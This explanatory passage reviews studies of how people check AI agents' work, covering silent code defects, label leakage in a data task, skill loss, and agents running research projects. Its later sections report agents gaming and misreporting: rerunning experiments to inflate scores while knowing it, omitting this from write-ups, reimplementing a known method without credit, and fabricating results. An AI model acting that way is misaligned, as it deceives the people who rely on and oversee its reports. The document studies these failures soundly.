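The experiment tested how closely people check an agent's code when nothing prompts them to. Each participant used the agent to write six short Python functions that a gym might need, such as one that builds a waiting list for a class. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They could submit a function only after it passed automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic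 functionality and that passing didn't guarantee correct code.

Two of each participant's six functions were correct, two had a silent defect, and two were visibly broken. The broken ones failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three. Each round had one function of each kind, in an order that varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

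### A refund that the agent ignored

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too. For a member with approved charges of A and refunds of R, it returned A instead of A − R, so a test without a refund can't reveal the defect, however many charges it includes.

If a participant tests the code with an approved charge of $40, the correct rule and the faulty one both give $40. They still both give $40 if the participant adds a cancelled charge of $25. If the participant adds a $40 refund instead, the total should be zero, but the faulty code still returns $40. This test reveals the fault without the participant reading any code, but the participant has to think of trying a refund.

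Rerunning an example that the faulty code already handles correctly won't reveal the defect. It is better to look through the requirements for one that the example doesn't cover. One participant did this in a task about merging duplicate class tags. The supplied example never included the same tag in both upper and lower case, so the participant tried that, and the code failed.

Agents make similar mistakes without anyone planting them. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, sorts hundreds of failures that the group recorded while building more than 15 applications with coding agents. In its example of one pattern, a shop takes 10% off orders over $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item over $40 instead. A basket with one $50 item costs $45 either way. Two $30 items should cost $54, but the faulty code charges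 $60. As with the refund, the test has to use a case where the two rules give different answers.

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did with each silently defective function. One of the 72 cases had no usable record, which left 71.

| Step reached | Cases | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Received a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 6 relied on the automatic checks alone |
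| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only generic checks; 2 repaired the defect another way |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different fault |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 didn't manage to fix it |

Most participants did more than they had to, but the largest group of failures was the 23 who made generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code without naming anything to look for. The five who tested for a fault other than the actual defect came closer. In the billing task, for example, a participant might try a cancelled charge but not a refund.

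Five more participants saw evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. Someone might run the refund test, see $40 and move on because the total looks reasonable. Working out the expected answer before running the test would make this less likely. Four others recognised the defect but handed over code that still had it, which is a reason to repeat the test that revealed the defect after a repair.

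The two remaining repairs bring the total to 28. According to the paper's text, both participants found the defect by reading the code and fixed it by hand. A figure caption attributes one of the repairs to a generic check, but the counts fit the text better.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. When participants had evidence, they repaired the defect in 26 of 35 cases, or 74%. This suggests that people most need help deciding what to test. Giving everyone the right test might not raise the repair rate to 74%, though, because those who thought of it themselves may have understood the task better. The researchers also had to infer the steps from visible actions, so a participant who read the code closely without typing could look like one who hadn't checked it.

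Some participants asked the agent to write tests. This can help, but the person then has to judge whether the tests are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied a similar problem with assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. They showed 86 Python programmers assertions that AI models had written, some of them wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

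One function in that study returns the items that two lists share, each listed once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion required two 1s, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall.

### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, Dissanayake's participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to repair a silent defect. The procedure partly explains the high ratings, since participants handed over a function only when they were satisfied with it. But ratings were nearly as high for failures as for successes, averaging 4.12 and 4.30 in the first round. Kaufman and Murali found the same pattern, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 whether or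 not the programmer had judged the assertion correctly.

Confidence seems to be a poor guide outside the laboratory too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 scientists' accounts of using AI for a programming task. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to how they had checked, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. These are recollections of a single task, so the scientists may have left out checks they had made.

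Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they repaired. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

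They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code, so another five minutes of checking might not have been enough to catch the missed defects. But finding an error seems to take longer even without a repair. In Kaufman and Murali's study, where nobody had to repair anything, programmers took an average of 123 seconds to identify an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

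Participants who repaired a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who repaired it may have used that time to read the code or think about unusual cases. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart signals, but neither reliably showed who was checking effectively.

Skill in Python appeared to help. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six programmers were beginners and seven were advanced, by their own rating, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Kaufman and Murali, however, found no evidence that experience or Python expertise improved accuracy. Judging one line of logic may take different skills from finding and fixing a fault in a function, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that an expert will catch what a beginner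 misses.

Participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at repairing defects than those who rarely did. Regular use of agents may teach people to write better briefs, but it gives them little practice at finding silent defects if nobody tells them which ones they missed.

### Better checks in the second round

In the second round, participants repaired 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. More of them produced evidence of the defect (57%, up from 42%), and fewer of those who had it misread it (one of 20, down from four of 15). The rate of extra checking was just over 91% in both rounds. After the researchers accounted for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognition and repair were statistically significant, but the increase in participants producing evidence was not.

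Seeing their first-round results may have made participants more suspicious. One who had failed a task they felt sure about said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks and the software could also explain some of the improvement. Every participant saw their results, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Confidence on the silently defective tasks hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

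A visible failure may also make people check more carefully for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visibly broken function, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Their overall figure for silent defects that followed a visible failure implies 14 repairs, one more than the total for these two groups. If the missing repair belongs to the smaller group, that group's repair rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

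Overall, participants repaired 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect either, because by the second round everyone had seen a visible failure in the first.

### How far the results apply

The 39% average hides large differences between the six defects:

| Task | Silent defect | A test that reveals it | Repaired |
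|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again after merging them | The same tag in upper and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | A newer reading further down the list | 4 of 12 |
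| Attendance | Drops members from all but one class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Room conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes | One class that starts as another ends | 1 of 12 |

The room-conflict defect was a "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". The code therefore merged a class from nine to ten with one from ten to eleven, although the two don't overlap. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, compared with 6.1 on billing, and their average confidence was still 4.08.

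Differences this large can decide whether delegation saves time. In the earlier example of the charity's donor list, the agent succeeded 80% of the time, checking took 20 minutes and a missed error added ten hours. If the office manager caught 75% of failures, as participants did in the billing task, the expected time would be 83 minutes. If she caught only 8%, the rate for room conflicts, it would be 147 minutes, longer than the two hours the job takes by hand. She could not easily tell which kind of defect she had.

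The catch rate could be higher or lower in real work than in the experiment. The functions were short, and someone reviewing a large program has much more to read. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious task would get more checking. But four of each person's six functions were faulty, and people have less reason to look for mistakes when an agent makes fewer of them. Bainbridge had warned that people are poor at watching for rare faults.

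By developers' own accounts, silent defects are common in real work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read code carefully reported fewer such cases. The survey doesn't show how often this happens to each developer.

Newer agents also leave defects that nobody planted. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build a software feature and then extend it over several stages, with hidden tests after each stage. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the completed features passed at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

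After a failed stage, the agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Some features are harder than others, which would produce part of this gap. But later stages also build on the faulty code, so a person who checks the first stage before the agent continues could prevent the need for more than one repair.

Dissanayake's study doesn't show whether people would have found more defects in a colleague's code, because all the code came from an agent. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection.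 The researchers didn't measure how many defects the participants found.

The gap between reviewers' confidence and their ability to detect errors also appears outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Participants used either an ordinary record of the agent's steps or a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new display. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent judged it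 had met, even when the agent was wrong.

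## Twenty professionals and a data task with no clear answer

The billing function in the gym experiment had one right answer, so a single well-chosen test could reveal its defect. Many tasks have no answer to test against, because part of the job is deciding what to produce. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a task like this. The participants had 30 minutes with the same agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left.

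### The request and the missing column

The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers, all from one large technology company. The company had used the task to assess applicants for data science jobs, who had several days to do it and no AI. The participants used GitHub Copilot as an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud while the researchers recorded them.

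The brief imitated a loose request from a product manager who wants to know whether a feature is worth building. Participants had to recommend a type of model and justify it, write code that ran from start to finish, show example results, and discuss what the company should consider before deploying the model. The data described employees' working patterns, such as their hours in meetings. The brief included a warning that the column showing who had left the company was missing and that participants would have to construct or simulate it.

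### Label leakage in four rows

A prediction model learns from cases where the outcome, called the label, is known. The facts it uses to predict the label are called features. In label leakage, the features contain information about the label that wouldn't be available when making a real prediction. In this task, the agent tended to invent the label from the features.

Suppose the agent assumes that overworked people leave. It marks everyone who works more than ten late hours a week as having left, then trains a model that uses late hours as a feature. The last column of this invented example shows who really left, which the data don't contain.

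| Employee | Late hours per week | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 3 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Chloe | 12 | Left | Left | Left |
| David | 5 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The model has learned only the ten-hour rule that the agent made up, so it matches the invented label in all four rows and the agent reports 100% accuracy. The model matches what really happened in only two of the four rows, which is no better than tossing a coin. Nobody working from the file could calculate this real accuracy.

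Testing the model on rows it hasn't seen, the usual safeguard, doesn't help here. If the model learns only from Ana and Ben, it might put the cut-off halfway between them, at 8.5 hours. It would then also get Chloe and David right, because the agent labelled all four with the same rule.

Leakage can also be harder to see. The agent might combine late hours and meeting hours into a "risk score", label the highest scorers as leavers, and then remove the score from the features. The model can still reconstruct the score from the two remaining columns, so Ma and colleagues gave no credit for removing it.

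They did accept models whose features came from an earlier period than the label. For example, a model could use working patterns from January to March to predict who will be overworked in April. This is a real prediction, though of overwork rather than of leaving. A participant could also present the results as a demonstration and explain that the company needs records of real departures before trusting any of the numbers.

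When the researchers gave agents the whole brief in one prompt, the agents made the circular error by default and reported accuracy of about 0.90 or higher. Anyone who checks only that the code runs and the score is good would therefore mistake the error for success.

### More finished work, less understanding

Each participant produced a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The researchers graded its completeness by how well it covered the four things the brief asked for. They graded its validity by how well the participant had dealt with the missing label, built a substitute, avoided leakage and tested the model. They also scored each participant's understanding on five points, such as whether the participant could explain how the substitute label worked. Two researchers rated how involved each participant had been, from 1 (the agent worked alone) to 5 (fully involved).

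Participants who were more involved tended to submit less complete notebooks (ρ = −0.59) but understand their work better (ρ = +0.73). Here ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put people in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding, while one data scientist got full marks for understanding with a notebook that was 12.5% complete. The seven participants who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score.

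Expertise explains some of this. The eight participants who reported the most data science experience averaged 51% for understanding, compared with 22% for the other twelve. But three of the eight scored zero, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. One of them set up three subagents, didn't look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before he could review the result.

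These are correlations, so they don't prove that involvement produced the understanding. People who already understand modelling may find it easier to get involved. The researchers also judged both involvement and understanding from the same think-aloud recordings, which could make the link look stronger than it is.

People who said beforehand that they trusted agents more were more confident in their output afterwards (ρ = +0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Novices also tended to overestimate how involved they would be. One designer said AI agents needed human leadership in his job, then sent just two prompts. In the first he pasted in the brief, and in the second he asked whether the prototype met all the requirements.

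### Weaker evidence on validity

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues write that participants who delegated more "were also more likely to produce invalid solutions". Their results support this claim less well than they support the findings on completeness and understanding. They report no correlation between involvement and validity. Participants who left the implementation to the agent averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it themselves. The figures were 62% for people with high understanding and 51% for those with low understanding, a difference that was not statistically significant.

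The scoring may also have favoured people who finished less of the task. Graders left out any criterion that didn't apply, so someone who never trained a model couldn't lose points for leakage. Suppose two participants each earn three of the four points for acknowledging the missing label and constructing a substitute. One stops there and gets a validity score of 75%. The other also trains a model, earning zero of two points because of leakage, and tests it properly, earning two of two. This lowers their validity score to 62.5%, or five of eight points.

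The study is therefore fairly good evidence that delegation left people with more finished work but less understanding of it. It doesn't settle whether their work was also less valid.

### Why nobody noticed the leakage

Fifteen participants submitted a notebook with a trained model, and 11 of those notebooks had label leakage. None of those 11 participants noticed, although four were experts. Only two of the 20 participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it. Ma and colleagues had chosen a task that makes this error likely, so 11 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents' analyses are wrong.

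A participant could have exposed the leakage by asking the agent, "Which columns did you use to decide who left, and does the model use them too?" But eight of the 20 couldn't say afterwards whether the data recorded who had left, though the brief had told them. Someone who doesn't realise the agent invented the label has no reason to ask how it did so.

Two participants did ask for a review. One had agents criticise each other's work, and the other, the designer, asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both notebooks were 100% complete, and neither review exposed the leakage. The designer's question was a poor test of what an agent can find, because a notebook can meet every requirement and still be circular. Two sessions are also too few to judge agents as reviewers.

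Reading more didn't necessarily help either. A designer who went through the agent's work said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading. Another tried to read it line by line, and both scored 38% for validity.

A second exercise, done without AI, shows which faults people miss even when they are looking for them. Participants reviewed a plan and a finished analysis of how employees used Copilot, in which the researchers had planted eight defects. Fourteen of the 20 noticed that the analysis dropped all the rows with no Copilot use, which it needed for comparison. Nobody noticed that the conclusions left out the main result. The correlations were about −0.005, practically no relationship, but the text explained only what a high or a negative correlation would have meant. A reader can find the dropped rows in the description of the method, but has to compare the numbers with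 the text to notice the missing result.

### Why involvement helps, and why it isn't enough

In the donor list example, the office manager didn't learn that she had to decide how to handle couples until the agent came across one. Predicting who will leave involves many decisions like this, such as whether "leaving" includes people the company dismisses, and whether the product manager wants to know who will leave within a month or within a year. If nobody makes these decisions, the agent will, and the person may see only the finished notebook. Someone who works with the agent in steps can question a choice before the rest of the analysis depends on it.

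Several participants worked this way. A product manager with data science experience charted the data first so that he could check the agent's answers. A data scientist chose the simplest signal of leaving so that he could follow what was going on. A software engineer gave the agent one step at a time because she found it hard to understand or correct a lot of code at once.

Working in steps gives people a chance to object, but they need to know enough to use it. One designer spent the session asking the agent sensible questions, including one about right-censoring, the problem that someone still employed when the data end may leave soon afterwards. He finished with almost nothing built and couldn't recall the details later. Claude Code's usage records also link expertise to success, but the tasks in those sessions varied.

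When the agent proposes its label, ten minutes with a data scientist would probably help a novice more than another half-hour of questioning the agent. This is a good time to check because every later result depends on the label. The check wouldn't catch everything, since four experts also missed the leakage, but an expert who only has to examine the label may be more likely to notice the problem than one who is also trying to finish a notebook.

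The study covered 20 people from one company doing one task with one agent, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The tight deadline matters most for the trade-off between finishing and understanding. With a few days, the people who worked slowly might have finished, and those who delegated might have gone back and studied the result. Newer models may also be more likely to avoid the leakage or warn the person about it.

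### Longer sessions in people's own fields

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded longer sessions in which people worked on problems from their own jobs. The 50 participants came from 40 occupations, including architecture, law and film editing. Each did two sessions, averaging 69 minutes, mostly with Claude. They planned the steps beforehand, so they started with a clearer goal than Ma's participants.

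The researchers labelled 692 cases in which a participant responded to an AI output. Participants used 65.9% of the outputs as they were, changed 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. An architect, for example, asked for a room layout and then rebuilt the walls in his design software. He kept the zoning he liked but corrected the lobby and storage areas. An agent can't learn from a correction made in another program unless somebody reports it. Lawyers changed 41% of outputs, about twice the rate in any other field.

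These figures show what people did with the work, but they don't measure whether it was right. Participants rated the output's quality five out of five 53.5% of the time, but no independent expert graded it. In Ma's study, people who trusted AI more were more confident in work that was no better than other people's, so the high ratings are weak evidence that the work was good.

The recordings show that people who reported having a clearer plan before they used AI also spent a larger share of each step working alone before turning to it (ρ = 0.53). Sessions in which the person and the agent worked in parallel more got slightly lower ratings for collaboration (ρ = −0.24). Hayati and colleagues suggest that parallel work takes extra coordination, though difficult problems could also lead to both parallel work and lower ratings.

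Handing off a task can slow someone down, as it did for a sound designer who asked Claude to analyse a promotional video and identify the moments that needed sound. Claude spent almost 20 minutes on the whole video and another ten on a fragment. By then the designer had finished most of the other work. Smaller requests, such as finding a particular sound effect, went better.

Hayati and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict people's reactions from the recordings. When a participant was about to reject an output, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted 71% of the time that they would use it unchanged. Every model's predictions of satisfaction also had a higher average error than always guessing the most common rating. People therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to detect that they are unhappy with its work.

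The participants were told to use the agent at least five times in the first session and at every step in the second. The study therefore doesn't show how much they would have delegated if left to themselves.

### What people learn while AI does the work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured whether people learn a new skill while AI helps them, rather than how well they understand one piece of work, as Ma and colleagues did. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run.

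The researchers gave half the programmers, chosen at random, a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010), which is about 15 percentage points, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives the averages as 50% and 67%, but a gap of 17 percentage points would be about 4.6 points. Its chart shows about 50% and 65%, which is closer to the reported difference. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

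The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught participants how Trio works. If so, an agent that gets the code right the first time removes some of the practice people need to recognise when its code is wrong.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

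| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
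| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The contrast between the first and fourth rows is encouraging, because both groups had the AI write the code and the fourth group took only about five minutes longer. But the two rows cover just six people, who chose for themselves how to work. Those who asked questions afterwards may have been keener to learn, so asking questions might not raise other people's scores by as much.

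Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant and expect an agent to have a larger effect because it requires less of the person. Balepur and colleagues had students build a variant of tic-tac-toe and randomly gave them either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The students with the agent met more of the requirements but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

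The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. When the researchers accounted for how well each student's first version worked, those who had used the agent did worse. Delegating a first version can therefore give someone better code to start from, but that code can be harder for them to extend than equally good code they wrote themselves.

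### Skills over weeks and months

Both experiments tested people on the same day. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews some studies that waited longer. In one, Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points below those who had studied without it. But Contractor and Reyes found that AI access raised 211 people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain things. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access.

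The design of the tool can matter as well. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students an ordinary chatbot for maths practice, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, without a detectable drop in exam scores. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI is making people in general more or less skilled. Much of it concerns students using chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about professionals who delegate to agents.

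People may also lose skills they already have, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated machinery. Budzyń and colleagues studied endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After AI came into use, their detection rate when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed. If the same thing happens to people who delegate to agents, they will catch a smaller share of errors over time, and a hand-off that saves time now may stop being worthwhile even if the agent doesn't get worse.

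## Research projects handed to agents

A research project that an agent has run for days is harder to judge than the circular models in Ma and colleagues' study, which one good question could have exposed. The project's conclusion may depend on hundreds of experiments, and the person who delegated it doesn't know the answer either. Two groups tested such hand-offs in 2026 by giving agents questions that people had already answered in work the agents hadn't seen.

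### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI on post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results until they succeeded or gave up.

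Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing baseline each agent's method achieved. Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The share fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that didn't come from the method itself. For example, if the baseline scored 50 on a test and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 51.5. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

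Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering it. They therefore had to implement a known idea rather than find a new one. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. Neither matched the original paper's results, so the agents had trouble implementing ideas as well as finding them.

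### What the write-ups left out

When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Chance affects each run's result, so an agent that repeats a run often enough and reports the best result can make a useless method look good. Suppose such a method scores 50 on average, the same as the baseline, and its runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5, and that 1.5-point difference is as large as the gain credited to Sol's method in the example above.

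In the transcripts, both models noted that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, then did them anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. They point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader who checked them sentence by sentence could have missed the problem.

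Sol has misreported its work elsewhere too. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results" in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, but METR had detected so many that it didn't settle on a figure.

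### Two unpublished questions

Epoch AI could compare its agents' methods by score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose questions that had no score to show whether an answer was good. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked agents to write a paper worth publishing there. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

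The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits, such as formality or caution, and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second question was about models that make predictions from tables, such as hospital records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and the true outcomes may not be known for months. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops but not for harmless changes, such as a switch to different units. It also had to show that its approach used a distinctive property of this type of model.

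Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for GPUs, and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

Both papers were clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. But the reviewers found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

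The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Some of the core researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. But the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

Two failures don't show that such hand-offs are never worthwhile. If a project would take a researcher 60 working days, writing the brief takes two and judging the paper takes three, then by the earlier formula the hand-off is worthwhile if the agent succeeds more than about 8% of the time. Even an agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail twice in a row about half the time. But an expert has to spend the three days judging the paper, and a quick reading by someone else wouldn't be enough.

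### The decisions that sank the projects

The persona agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two, ending its exploration after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small experiments on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, it decided that no such detector could exist and set out to write a paper saying so, without looking for a seventh approach or testing the first six properly.

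After that, the agents mostly improved papers whose main ideas were too weak. The set-up's built-in AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer. Both agents finished with over half their model budget unspent, so more money probably would not have helped.

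An expert who looked at the persona project after five hours could have asked why two of the three planned methods were still untested. At hour 14 of the detector project, an expert could have asked whether six small experiments on artificial data could support such a broad conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, wrote that he knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. He could have told the agent this on the first day, and explained that their failure didn't rule out other signals.

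No one tested whether such a checkpoint would have saved either project. AI reviewers had already given the agents many of the right criticisms, but mixed with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A person would probably have had to choose the next direction as well as object to the current one, collaborating on that decision while still delegating the engineering. That person would also need to know the field. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, commented in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one", which a novice might have mistaken for progress.

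### How to audit one claim

The detector paper claimed that the agent's own simple detector beat two published ones, Detectron and D3M. A reader can check a claim like this in stages, starting with the one that takes the least work.

The first check is what data the comparison used. The paper measures detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen harmful change than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The agent's detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes but 0.60 on real ones, and the paper didn't compare it with competing detectors there. The claim therefore holds at most for artificial changes.

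Next, the reader should trace the number to its log. The main text and the appendix describe different rules for raising the alarm, and Nguyen couldn't tell which one produced the results table. The log should show which program ran, with which settings and on which data. If the log doesn't match the description, the number may be accurate but belong to a different detector.

The reader can then rerun the experiment, which is fairly easy because the agent supplied a script for reproducing its results. Running the script unchanged shows whether the code produces the reported number. Running it with different random choices shows how much the number depends on luck. Both runs would repeat any unfairness in the comparison, so a matching number doesn't show that the comparison was fair.

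The agent compared its detector with its own version of D3M, even though the original code was public. If that version was weaker than the original, the agent's detector could have beaten it without being any good. The reader should run the published code on the same data and give both detectors the same amount of tuning. Even a win in that comparison might not be a new result, because Nguyen thought the agent's detector was either an existing method or part of one.

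Finally, the reader should check for omitted runs by matching every experiment in the logs, or on the GPU bill, to the paper. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in either project. In Epoch AI's experiment, this check would have revealed the reruns. Comparing the average of all the method's runs with the average of the same number of baseline runs would correct for them, because both would have an equal chance of being lucky.

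When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with Sol, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result in its paper. In Epoch AI's experiment, the same model hid its reruns, possibly because the task gave it a number to beat, though the set-ups differed in other ways too. An honest report on one task is weak evidence that the agent's next report will be honest.

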